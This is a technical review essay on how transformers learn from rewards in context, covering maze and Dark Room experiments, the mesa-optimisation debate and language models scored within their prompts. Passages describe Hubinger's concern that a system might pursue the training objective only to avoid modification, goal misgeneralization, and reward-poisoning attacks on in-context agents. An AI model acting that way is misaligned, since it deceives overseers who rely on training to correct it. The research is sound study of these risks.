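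Fang and Rajan's main model has three layers. They trained it as a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with the best action as the label. Its records are offline data, so the model doesn't choose which parts of the environment to explore.

The experiments used two kinds of environment, an open five-by-five grid and a tree-shaped maze with seven layers. In the maze, corridors branch out from a root, and only one route connects any two places. A binary tree of this depth has 127 positions, and two dead ends can be 12 steps apart.

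Each environment has its own codes for its states, and the test environments use codes that never occurred in training. The network therefore has to work out from the record how the states are connected, whereas in Dark Room the agent receives its coordinates.

Once the record contained a single reward, the model earned nearly the maximum return. All the accounts so far could explain this, including Sam Marks's rule of going back to where the reward was. The model's shortcuts are more informative. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the model took a more direct one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. The direct route isn't in the record, so an agent that repeated a rewarded route would never take it, nor would a planner that only chains together recorded transitions or a TD learner with a separate estimate for each state. The model must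 be using something it learned in training about how grids are laid out. A Bayesian would call this a prior over environments, so the shortcuts don't count against the Bayesian view.

### Looking for values and plans

If the model chose actions by comparing values, its activations should contain those values. Fang and Rajan trained decoders to predict the value of the query state from the model's activations, mainly at the query token. In the trees, the decoded values were reliable only within two to three steps of the reward, though an appendix gives the limit as one to two steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the decoder accounted for 53% of the variation in the true values.

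This short range is weaker evidence against the TD account than it first appears. In the construction by Wang and colleagues, credit moves back one transition per layer, so a three-layer network using it with separate features for each state would have useful estimates only within three steps of the reward. That is close to what Fang and Rajan observed. But these estimates couldn't explain how the model behaves in the rest of the maze. If the reward is at a dead end of a seven-level binary tree, only 6 of the 127 positions, including the rewarded one, are within three steps of it.

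The decoding test could also miss values that the network stores. A network trained to output the best action does not need to compute a value for the query state, and it could keep values at the memory tokens instead, as the softmax construction does. A thorough search for values would therefore have to cover the memory tokens as well as the query.

Fang and Rajan ran two tests for step-by-step planning, and neither found the dependence on intermediate steps that such planning would require. The first used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. A planner that simulates moving from the current state to the reward one step at a time needs every remembered transition along the way, so all of them should contribute to its choice. The second test blocked attention to the intermediate states. If the model traced its route through these states when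 choosing, it should no longer be able to find its way.

Blocking the query's attention tests only for planning at the moment of choice. The memories can still exchange information in earlier layers, so one memory may already contain the relevant information from several others when the query attends to it. The result is therefore compatible with the network computing all or part of the route while processing its memories.

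*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found plans in another network, a recurrent agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward. Small probes could read from the agent's activations how it planned to move itself and the boxes, and changing the activations along the probes' directions could alter what it did. The agent could improve its plans when given extra time to compute, and this ability emerged during training together with the ability to solve more puzzles with extra time. The agent stores its knowledge of Sokoban in its weights, so it isn't an in-context learner, but the study shows what positive evidence of planning looks like and that training on reward can produce planning.

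### A map for the grid and tags for the tree

Fang and Rajan propose a different algorithm for each environment. In the grid, the model uses the transitions in its context to place the states on a map. If moving east leads from one code to another, the second code belongs one square to the right of the first, and enough of these relations determine the whole layout. Squares in the same position have similar representations across environments, even though their codes differ. To choose an action, the model computes the angle from the current state to the goal and moves in that direction.

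Suppose the current square is at (1, 2) on this map and the goal is at (4, 3). The goal is three squares east and one north, or about 18 degrees north of due east, so the model moves east. This calculation doesn't require information about the squares in between, which explains how the model can take shortcuts through places the record doesn't connect. The same rule would also move it into a wall if there were one in the way.

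Once the map exists, this is very close to the rule Marks proposed for Dark Room. Building the map from unfamiliar codes is the difficult part, and his rule didn't require it. *Building spatial world models from sparse transitional episodic memories* (2025) reports a similar ability in a model that assembles maps from separate remembered transitions. In that model too, the geometry of the internal representations matches that of the environment.

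Angles don't help in the tree, because two dead ends that are close together in space may be many steps apart. According to Fang and Rajan, the model tags the remembered transitions that lie on the path from the root to the reward. When it has to act, it looks for the current state among the tagged transitions. If the state is there, it takes the tagged move. Otherwise, it moves to the parent, the next position towards the root.

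This rule gives the shortest route from every position. If the reward lies below the current position, that position is on the path from the root to the reward, and its tag points to the correct branch. If the reward lies anywhere else, the learner has to go up first. Six tags are therefore enough to find the reward from any of the 127 positions.

### Are the tags values under another name?

Both the tags and the values in TD learning spread from the reward to earlier states along remembered transitions. A small tree illustrates the similarity. Position 1 is the root, with positions 2 and 3 below it. Positions 4 and 5 are below 2, and positions 6 and 7 are below 3. Entering position 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The values in the table assume the best policy and a discount factor of 0.8.

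| Position | Steps to reward | Value | Tagged move | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | To 5 | To 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | To 2 | To 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | None | To 2 (parent) |
| 3 | 3 | 0.64 | None | To 1 (parent) |
| 6 and 7 | 4 | 0.512 | None | To 3 (parent) |

An agent that always moved towards the higher value would make the same choices. The tags are even a value function in their own right, for an imaginary agent that can only move down the tree and doesn't discount later rewards. Its values satisfy

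V(s) = max [R(c) + V(c)]

where the maximum runs over the positions c directly below s, and R(c) is the reward for entering c. V is 1 at every position above the reward and 0 everywhere else. A tagged move is one for which the quantity in brackets is 1.

Neuroscientists have a similar idea about replay, in which the brain reactivates memories of past experience. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes the common speculation that replay in reverse order passes information backward from a reward to update the predicted values of earlier actions. In one theory, the brain also prioritises the updates that will most improve later behaviour. Tagging only the path from the root would be an extreme form of this selectivity.

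However, the tags lack most of what makes TD learning useful. They don't record how large a reward is, how far away it is or how reliably it arrives, and the network doesn't compute them by correcting an earlier estimate. Suppose one branch leads to a reward of 1 on the next step and another to a reward of 3 on the fourth step. The second branch is worth 3 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.54 with a discount factor of 0.8, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.375 with a discount factor of 0.5. Plain tags would mark both branches without showing which is better.

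How closely the process resembles TD learning also depends on how the network computes the tags. Spreading a tag backward by one transition per layer would take six layers for a reward at the bottom of the maze, twice as many as the main model has. The network could instead double its reach with each layer, as in the method that Zhao and colleagues use to complete many TD steps at once. Or it could give each position an address, such as left-right-left. The address of every position on the path to the reward would then match the beginning of the reward's address, so a single comparison could find the whole path. In that case nothing would spread backward from the reward, and only the result would resemble TD learning.

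Tags and values recommend the same moves in a tree with one reward, so the model's moves in such a tree can't distinguish them. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, describe a better procedure, which is to search for histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree, fix that set before examining the transformer, and then measure how far its action probabilities are from each candidate's. If the transformer is within 0.1 of one candidate and all the candidates are more than 0.2 apart, that candidate must be the closest. A maze with two unequal rewards would provide histories on which tags and values disagree. Wu and colleagues caution that even a clear best match is only the best description among the candidates and doesn't identify a unique internal algorithm.

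### A closer look at a path-finding circuit

The most detailed precedent for the tree algorithm comes from a task without rewards. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, gave a six-layer transformer the connections of a 16-node tree, listed in random order, along with the root and a goal at one of the dead ends. It learned to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

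The first layer gathers each connection into one token by copying the parent's name to the position of the child. A linear probe could then identify the connection from that token almost perfectly. The network also copies the goal to the final position, where it will predict the next step. In each later layer, an attention head finds the connection that leads to the current node and copies that node's parent, so the network climbs one level per layer from the goal towards the root.

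To check this, the team replaced a head's output with the output it produced on a different tree. They chose pairs of trees in which the two outputs should mean the same thing, because the same node lay the relevant number of levels above the goal in both trees. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps. This is stronger evidence than blocking attention provides, because it tests what information a head passes on as well as whether the network needs it.

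When a path has more steps than the network has layers, the network also climbs the tree from several intermediate nodes. It does this at other token positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, and merges the pieces at the final position. The register tokens serve as working memory and hold partial answers in exactly Fang and Rajan's sense. When this also fails, the network checks whether the nodes below the current one are dead ends.

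*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows theoretically that, in a similar task, a single attention layer with suitable weights can output the path from the goal to the root by attending to the parent of the current node at each step. The transformer generates one node at a time, so its depth doesn't limit the length of the path. To output the path from the root to the goal, it first works backward from the goal and then reverses the result.

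Both studies put the goal in the prompt, whereas Fang and Rajan's model has to find it from a reward. The studies make it plausible that a transformer would learn to climb trees and store pieces of a path, but they don't show that Fang and Rajan's model does it the same way.

### How far the finding reaches

The evidence against TD learning and planning comes from one architecture and small models, although Fang and Rajan also checked a six-layer model. Both environments are regular enough for a specialized method to work, and the two methods share little beyond storing something useful in advance. A network trained on irregular mazes, or on tasks with random outcomes, might have to estimate values.

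The training objective probably matters at least as much. The transformers that learned TD updates on Boyan's chain were trained to estimate values, whereas Fang and Rajan trained theirs to predict the best action, which any method that finds the right action can do. The two results are compatible, since each network learned a method suited to its objective.

Wu and colleagues observed the effect of the training objective more directly. In their task, an agent has to guess a hidden answer and can first pay for observations from several tools. Models trained on the final outcome learned to make different decisions from models trained on scores for individual steps. When the researchers changed the step scores to better match the preferences of an agent that maximises the outcome, the learned decisions also moved closer to those preferences. Their agents also chose which observations to collect.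 Fang and Rajan used offline records, which leave out that part of reinforcement learning, so the two proposed algorithms don't explain how a network would decide where to explore before it has found a reward.

Larger models provide only coarse evidence about stored partial answers. Of the 2,048 attention heads that *Reward Is Enough* examines in Qwen3-32B, 249 significantly favoured high-scoring answers and 348 low-scoring ones. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would produce about 100 such heads. Heads that favour high scores are more common in the middle layers, while heads nearest the output mostly favour low scores. These are correlations, but *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) includes an intervention in which removing the score tokens had little effect in a language model's early layers and by far the largest effect in its late ones.

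If a model tagged its memories in advance, the reward should matter earlier, while the model is writing the tags. But in these experiments the model answers the same prompt repeatedly, each answer has its own score, and there is no path to pass credit along. The same intervention on a language model in a tree maze would be a fairer test, especially if it also covered the TD-like features that researchers have found in Llama.

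## Is the reward fixed in the weights or supplied by the context?

A network that relied on plain tags, like those in Fang and Rajan's tree maze, might return to a reward of 1 as readily as to a reward of 3. So knowing how a network navigates doesn't tell us which outcomes its behaviour favours, or whether different rewards in its context would change them.

The three imaginary networks that behave alike in Dark Room correspond to three hypotheses. The context hypothesis is that the weights hold a general procedure for increasing whatever number the network receives as reward. The fixed-goal hypothesis is that pretraining has put a goal into the weights, such as reaching the one special square in a room, and the network uses rewards only as evidence of how to get there. The imitation hypothesis is that the network has no objective and only continues a record in which behaviour improves, so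 high reward is a by-product.

The first two can't be entirely separate, because the weights have to determine which part of the input counts as reward and that more of it is better. In Dark Room, the reward has its own token at a regular place in the sequence. A network could learn during pretraining to increase the number in that place, while the context supplies the number itself. Similarly, a thermostat's wiring fixes what the dial controls, and the user chooses the temperature. Such a network would adapt if researchers changed which squares give reward, but not if they moved the reward to an unfamiliar place in the input.

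### What counts as having an objective

The usual vocabulary for these questions comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They distinguish what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. By their definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap's designer optimised it to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't an optimiser because it runs no search.

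"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and its learned objective a mesa-objective. A system's behavioural objective is whatever its behaviour appears to optimise. Every system has one, even a brick, whose behavioural objective is trivially to do what it does. A distilled transformer that ends up on the rewarded square has the behavioural objective of collecting reward, at least in Dark Room. Showing that it has a mesa-objective would require evidence from inside the network.

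Hubinger and colleagues also describe two ways the training objective can enter a network. In internalisation, weight updates adjust the network's own objective until it matches the training objective. In modelling, the training objective becomes part of the network's model of the world, perhaps because information about it arrived through the input, and the network's own objective may differ. They were mainly worried about a capable system that models the training objective and pursues it only to avoid being modified. An in-context learner is a much simpler setting for studying the distinction because it receives its reward as an input.

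They add that training can write information about rewards into the weights without making it part of an objective, since it may just be part of a prior over tasks. A network trained on Dark Room could store the fact that exactly one square gives a reward, and this would help it whether its goal was to increase the observed reward, reach a fixed kind of square or predict another agent's moves. Finding such information in the weights would therefore not show that the goal is stored there too.

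### What each kind of training encourages

Algorithm distillation trains a network only to predict the source agents' actions accurately. If those agents learn to increase whatever reward they receive, and the records cover many kinds of reward, then the best predictions require the network to respond to rewards as the agents did. Such a network would behave as the context hypothesis predicts, at least within the range of its records. But if every record contains one square with a reward of 1 and many with a reward of 0, the rule "return to any square with an unusual signal" predicts the moves equally well.

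In a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), the preference comes from whoever labels the best actions. Some other imitation methods also give the network the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. As Moeini and colleagues point out, this number isn't available at test time, so designers must estimate it. Such a network takes a target return from its context, but it has only learned which actions went with high returns in its training data.

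Training on reward over several episodes pushes a network more directly to raise reward, but it doesn't determine where the goal is stored. Wang and colleagues gave the same reward signal to their recurrent network as an input and to the algorithm that adjusted its weights. As long as the two signals match, a network that acts to raise its reward input scores exactly as well as one that pursues whatever the reward measures. If the same objects give reward in every task, the network doesn't need the reward input.

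Training on total reward can also produce agents that collect far less of it than agents trained another way. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) tested three agents trained on total reward in a room with hidden treasures. Exploring the room loses reward at first, and an agent needs more than three later episodes of using what it found to make up for one episode of exploration. The three agents learned to explore as little as possible. First-Explore, which trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit and then combines them, collected ten times as much reward over ten episodes.

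Some agents receive rewards in training but none at test time. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), many methods for this case remove rewards from the inner loop entirely. Such an agent has to rely on its weights and on observations other than reward. The opposite case is unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with the standard kind. Here the agent trains without rewards and first encounters them at test time. Its weights can't encode a goal learned from rewards, so the context has to supply the goal.

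Estimating values does not involve pursuing anything, because the network only outputs a number. In the linear construction by Wang, Blaser and colleagues, the rewards affect the output only through sums and fixed multipliers, so tripling every reward triples every value. In the two-state example, a reward of 3 for leaving B would make the estimates converge to 2 for A and 4 for B, instead of 2/3 and 4/3. The computation works just as well with unfamiliar rewards. If a program used these estimates to choose actions, the combined system would pursue whatever reward was in the context. Evidence that a network computes TD errors is therefore not enough to show that the network itself has an objective.

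### An invented test with rewards of 3 and −1

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent has trained only on versions of Dark Room in which one square gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there and the others give 0. In one test, square X still gives 1 and square Y gives 3. X is four moves from the start and Y is six, so in a 20-step episode, an agent that goes to X and stays earns 17, and one that goes to Y and stays earns 45. In the other test, one square gives −1 per step and the rest give 0. The context already contains a visit to each square with a nonzero reward.

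| Hypothesis | X pays 1, Y pays 3 | One square costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Context: raise the number that arrives | Goes to Y | Avoids the square |
| Fixed goal: reach a square with an unusual signal | Goes to either, perhaps the nearer one | Returns and stays |
| Fixed goal: reach a square that pays exactly 1 | Goes to X | Searches elsewhere |
| Imitation: continue the record | Depends on the training records, perhaps the square where recent episodes ended | Wanders like a beginner or returns, depending on the records |

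The visits have to be in the context from the start. During training, no square gave a reward above 1, so an agent that found a reward of 1 had nothing to gain from searching further. Even a network that acts to increase whatever reward it receives could have learned to stop exploring at that point. If it found X first and never discovered Y, that would be a failure to explore and only weak evidence about its objective.

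Avoiding the penalized square doesn't show that the context supplies the reward either, because a network with the fixed goal of finding a reward of exactly 1 would also avoid it. The choice between X and Y distinguishes the two possibilities.

A network with a good procedure for raising reward could still fail either test because the numbers are unfamiliar and it doesn't represent 3 as more than 1. If the designer gave each reward value its own learned vector, the vector for 3 would be untrained, and the network's response to it would be arbitrary. If the reward enters as an ordinary number, a value of 3 could still push the activations outside the range in which later layers work properly.

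Success can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose an attention head gives each past step a score of twice its reward. After the exponential in the softmax, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have relative weights of 1, 7.4 and 403, and a reward of −1 has a weight of 0.14. Given one step on X (reward 1) and one on Y (reward 3), the head puts 98% of its attention on Y. It also largely ignores the square with the negative reward. A network that used this head for Marks's shortcut, going back to where the reward was, could therefore pass both tests because of how the softmax extrapolates. To detect the shortcut, researchers could let Y give its reward of 3 only once per episode while X gives 1 on every step. Going to X would then yield a total reward of 17 and going to Y only 3, but the head would still put more attention on Y.

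Researchers could also avoid unfamiliar numbers. If one square gave a reward of 0 and every other square gave 1, a network that acts to increase reward would stay off the 0 square, while one that seeks out unusual squares would go to it. Or they could include rewards of −1 and 3 in other training tasks, so that the network would have been trained on those values but not on their use in Dark Room.

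### The 2020 dispute about learned learning algorithms

In 2020, Adam Scholl started a debate among AI safety researchers on an online forum about what learning with frozen weights reveals about a network. He reported on an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, who described how a second reinforcement learning algorithm had seemed to emerge in his group's recurrent networks without anyone designing it. In Botvinick's account, this requires a network with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its weights, and training tasks that resemble one another. After training, the networks also adjusted how fast they learned when the payoffs became more volatile. Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

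Rohin Shah replied that basic theory predicts the result. In a bandit task, the agent can't observe which arm is best, and whenever part of the situation is hidden, a good policy has to depend on the history. A network that chooses an arm based on past rewards is then doing the same kind of thing as a network that plays Pong based on where the ball is. Shah accepted that it was reasonable to call such a policy a learning algorithm, but he saw practically no evidence that the weights encoded a search. Evan Hubinger agreed that the results weren't evidence about internal structure. Another participant observed that the reward is just one more part of the policy's input.

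Shah's objection holds for any experiment that measures only improvement, since all three hypotheses predict that a well-trained network will improve. But they predict different results when the meaning of the reward changes.

Abram Demski first took Scholl's report as significant evidence of learned optimisation, but later decided that it provided only a little. He distinguished search from control. A searcher considers several options and picks the one that scores best. A controller, such as a thermostat, responds to feedback and moves toward a target without comparing alternatives. An agent that becomes more likely to pull an arm each time that arm gives a reward is a controller, so it would not be an optimiser under the definition that Hubinger's team proposed. Demski thought controllers might be less of a safety concern because they don't plan with a model of the world. A learned reinforcement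 learning algorithm could be an exception, since it can adapt to new situations and arrive at novel behaviour.

Search and control describe how a network reaches an outcome, so neither determines where its reward comes from. A searcher or a controller can pursue either a reward supplied in its context or a goal fixed in its weights.

Demski also described a deflationary possibility close to the imitation hypothesis. A weather model that has learned that rainy days come in runs will predict more rain after a rainy day. If the patterns in its training data vary enough, its predictions will start to look like the output of a general learning algorithm, although it has only learned a good model of the data. Demski saw no sharp line between learning such a model and learning a general learning algorithm.

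One of Demski's suggestions is directly relevant to the fixed-goal hypothesis. If rewards are rare, training might favour a network that generates its own, more frequent feedback, for example for getting closer to a likely goal. This network would learn from the rewards in its context while also following a second reward fixed in its weights. Hubinger offered a different reason why learning would move into the activations. An ordinary weight update comes only after the agent has acted and received a reward, so the network itself has to work out anything the agent needs before then. Neither Demski nor Hubinger presented an experiment to support these suggestions.

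### Hiding or swapping the reward

Hubinger had already proposed a suitable experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). Researchers would train an agent that receives its previous reward as part of its observation, then alter the observed reward at test time and see whether the agent keeps optimising the original reward or switches to the new one. For comparison, they would train one agent that never sees its reward and another that sees the reward for each action in advance. Under pure internalisation, the agent should keep optimising the old reward or do badly on both. Under pure modelling, it should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger also described a network whose objective points to something in its model of the world, which resembles the mixed case, where the context fills a reward slot.

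The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) still listed this as a proposed experiment. Few published studies of agents trained from scratch come close to it. Several run a weaker test, in which they remove the reward input. Without that input, the bandit networks of 2016 fell to chance. *MAMBA* (2024) reports a return of 156.2 with reward in the observation and 11.5 without it, in a task where the agent has to find goals in several rooms. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the previous reward made an agent adapt much worse to a point-robot task when it had to collect its own data, but made relatively little difference when it received recorded data. These results show that reward carries information the agents need, but that would be true whether reward is their objective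 or only a clue, so the results don't distinguish the hypotheses.

Swapping rewards is a more revealing test. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world with a heart that gives a reward of +1 and a trap that gives −1. The agent and both objects start each episode in random positions, and the agent can see where both objects are. They trained two types of agent to maximize total reward over 500 steps, which spanned several episodes. One was an ordinary recurrent network like those of 2016. The other, called SymLA, replaces each weight in a neural network with a small recurrent network, and all of these small networks share the same weights. Because of this symmetry, SymLA can't build a preference for hearts into its weights and has to discover from the rewards which object to collect.

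At test time, the team swapped the rewards, so the trap gave +1 and the heart −1. The ordinary network collected the heart and received negative rewards. SymLA started near zero, as it had before the swap, and learned to collect the trap. The team trained each type of agent three times and ran 100 tests.

The ordinary network's failure is good evidence for a preference in the weights. Unfamiliar reward values can't easily explain it, since +1 and −1 both occurred in training. Hearts were always good during training, so the network didn't need to use the reward. The team also describe a simpler case. If the first arm of a bandit gives much more reward in every training task, a recurrent network can learn to pull it regardless of what it receives. A fixed preference isn't inevitable, since distilled transformers handled the reversed bandit in Laskin's experiments. However, the best arm varied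 across the training tasks in those experiments.

SymLA's success fits the context hypothesis, although a fixed goal of finding whichever object gives +1 would produce the same behaviour. A second test makes the context hypothesis somewhat more plausible. Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA in a grid world where the reward depended on progress toward a target, then tested it on balancing a pole, with reward for keeping the pole upright and centred. SymLA improved at the new task but the ordinary network didn't, a difference due more to the architecture than to the training objective. A goal such as reaching a target square wouldn't help SymLA balance a pole, so its weights must contain something more general.

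### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Another experiment keeps the reward accurate but gives the agent a misleading companion. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) trained an agent in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. The agent gets a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake, and it can observe its past reward. An expert bot sometimes shows the correct order and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot had gone.

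In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired this agent with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert and accumulated penalties, doing far worse than a random policy when averaged over 100 random seeds. An agent acting to increase its observed reward would have followed the anti-expert to the first few spheres, noticed the penalties and started to explore.

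The team argue that this is not a general breakdown, because the agent still navigated skilfully around obstacles with the anti-expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map, as one would expect from a network that can't interpret its input. The agent's behaviour with the anti-expert was consistent with the goal of following its partner, which is enough to attribute that goal to it under the definition Shah and colleagues use. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent the goal internally, and a habit of copying nearby movement would produce the same behaviour, so the result doesn't establish a learned objective in Hubinger's sense.

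*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports the same tendency to follow wrong demonstrations, even after the bot has left, and explains that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had little reason to behave differently. It proposes training with more varied partners. Shah's team tried a similar remedy in CoinRun, a platform game whose coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained on the normal game ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the coin's position varied within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. Small differences in the training tasks can therefore change which goal is fixed in the weights.

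### Rewards that mislead on purpose

The most detailed numbers come from security research. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied an attacker that changes the rewards in a DPT's context while the model's weights stay fixed. The agent sees an altered reward on 40% of steps, but the team scores it on the true rewards. Another network learns which changes do the most damage, within a limit on their size.

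They compared the standard DPT with one that received further training under attack. In this training, the records contained altered rewards, but the labels still gave the truly best action. The table shows the results when both networks face attackers trained against the standard DPT. Lower regret is better. Darkroom2 is a five-by-five Dark Room with two goals, which give rewards of 1 and 2.

| Task and measure | Network | True rewards | Altered rewards |
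|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, regret | Standard DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Five-armed bandit, regret | Trained under attack | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Linear bandit, regret | Standard DPT | 3.35 | 71.42 |
| Linear bandit, regret | Trained under attack | 3.89 | 2.50 |
| Darkroom2, reward | Standard DPT | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Darkroom2, reward | Trained under attack | 267.4 | 267.5 |

The standard DPT clearly depends on the rewards in its context. In Darkroom2, an agent that went straight to the lesser goal and stayed there would collect nearly 200 over the 200 steps, more than the DPT collected under attack. Some altered rewards were −1 or 3, which Darkroom2 never produces, but these unfamiliar values probably weren't the main problem, because random alterations lowered the score only to 266.2.

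These losses fit both the context hypothesis and the fixed-goal hypothesis. An agent that tries to raise the observed number will follow a false reward, and so will an agent that treats the number as evidence of where the true goal is. The total altered reward that each agent observed would be a useful additional measure. A high observed total with a low true total would suggest that the agent was following the numbers successfully, while low totals on both would suggest confusion.

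The network trained under attack did about as well in the linear bandit with altered rewards as with true ones, and in Darkroom2 it scored the same in both conditions. Its weights must therefore contain some information about how attackers distort rewards, and it must use this to infer the best action instead of simply raising the observed reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms, as posterior sampling with a correction for the attack.

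This correction depends on the attacks used in training. In the five-armed bandit, the network trained on simpler attacks had a regret of 88.1 against attackers that adapt to the agent's earlier moves, compared with 22.8 against the attacks it was trained on. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1. The network had learned to discount particular kinds of false reward but had no general way to tell true rewards from false ones.

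The experiment shows that a transformer can treat reward as evidence about something else, but not that it pursues that other thing. Both versions of the DPT learned to predict a labelled action, and the extra training changed only which records were paired with which labels. The imitation hypothesis can therefore still describe both versions, even though one follows false rewards and the other largely resists them.

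The same architecture can thus follow the observed reward or correct for it, depending on its training. None of these studies runs the full X and Y test, in which a frozen agent already knows about two rewards and has to choose between them after their sizes change. Language models are easier to test this way because researchers can write any reward into the prompt. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies how these models use scores in their prompts.

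## What language models do when the reward in their context changes

Two groups have studied how language models improve when the prompt contains their earlier answers and scores, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Reward Is Enough*, by Kefan Song and colleagues, concludes that language models carry out reinforcement learning while they answer. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that models improved about as much when the rewards were false or missing as when they were accurate.

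### Improving from scores alone

In Song's experiments, the model answers a question, and then a program adds the word "Reward" and a number. The next prompt contains the question, the earlier answers with their rewards, and a short instruction. In the main version, the instruction alternates between asking for a completely different answer and one that scores higher. Another version lets the model choose between the two.

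One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, played the game and scored its own steps: 3 if it was sure that the remaining numbers could make 24, 1 if that was likely, and 0 if it was impossible. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it began one attempt with 10 − 4 = 6. This step scored 3, because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. The model then computed 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0, because no operation on 7 and 9 makes 24. A learner that used these scores would keep the first step and change the second.

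The table compares this method with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers, and Reflexion, in which it writes notes on what went wrong. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for strong high-school students. The last column gives the best result from many independent attempts for the first two tasks and the average result of a single attempt for the competitions.

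| Task and model | Scores in context | Self-Refine | Reflexion | No earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4.1 (% solved) | 90 | 47 | 44 | 49 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini (points out of 100) | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B (% solved) | 46.7 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-32B (% solved) | 33.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 9.1 |

The results for the first two tasks are the best within a run, so 90% means the model solved 90 of 100 puzzles at least once in 50 rounds. In a creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of four unrelated sentences. An automatic judge preferred the method's stories to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Self-Refine's 86%. The advantage mostly disappeared when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering. With the method, it then solved 80.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 83.3% with Self-Refine, and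 its HMMT score equalled Reflexion's.

Most of these comparisons can't show that the reward matters, because the independent attempts lack the earlier answers as well as the scores. *Reward Is Enough* therefore includes versions without useful rewards, and they did worse. So did a version that kept only the last three rounds in the prompt. But neither no-reward version removes only the reward. One sets every reward to 0, which in the Game of 24 marks every step as hopeless, including the good ones. The other omits the rewards but also asks for a completely different answer in every round, so the model can't build on a promising attempt.

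A test with research abstracts is better evidence. GPT-4.1 mini had to write abstracts for 30 papers from their titles, all published after its training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Reflexion reached 0.46, and the model with scores in its context reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so information about them had to come from the rewards. However, the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so an abstract that grew longer would also score higher. Repeating the experiment with random scores would show how much of the gain depends on the real ones.

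The attention heads that respond to rewards in Qwen3-32B support the more limited claim that the model processes the rewards in its context. Song's team found these heads by labelling past answers with a 1 or a 10 at random, so the heads must respond to the number rather than the quality of the answer. Kwon's team agree that the model processes the rewards, but disagree with Song's team about how much the rewards change what the model does next.

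### Flipping, randomising and deleting the reward

Kwon and colleagues used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, and they also used ScienceWorld. In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each benchmark, for 50 rounds on the programming problems and 10 in ScienceWorld. Its prompt contained earlier attempts with one of four kinds of reward:

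- the true reward;
- a flipped reward, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst;
- a reward drawn at random from those that occur in the task;
- no reward at all.

The model clearly did better with true rewards than without any earlier attempts. It did about as well with random rewards or none as with true ones, and it stayed well above that baseline of no earlier attempts even with flipped rewards. None of the six comparisons of true rewards with random or missing ones was statistically significant, but the uncertainty is fairly large. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of true rewards over no rewards runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so a gain of several percentage points in tests passed remains possible.

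In these runs, better rewards might also lead a model to produce better attempts, which would then enter its later prompts. The team therefore ran another experiment in which every condition had the same five attempts and only the rewards differed. It covered six models and 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the earlier attempts with true rewards brought no improvement. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive, with true rewards doing better than both. Every model had between 0 and 2 reward-sensitive problems out of 30 on each benchmark, even though GPT-5 mini improved on 23 of the HumanEval+ problems and Llama 3.1 8B on only 3.

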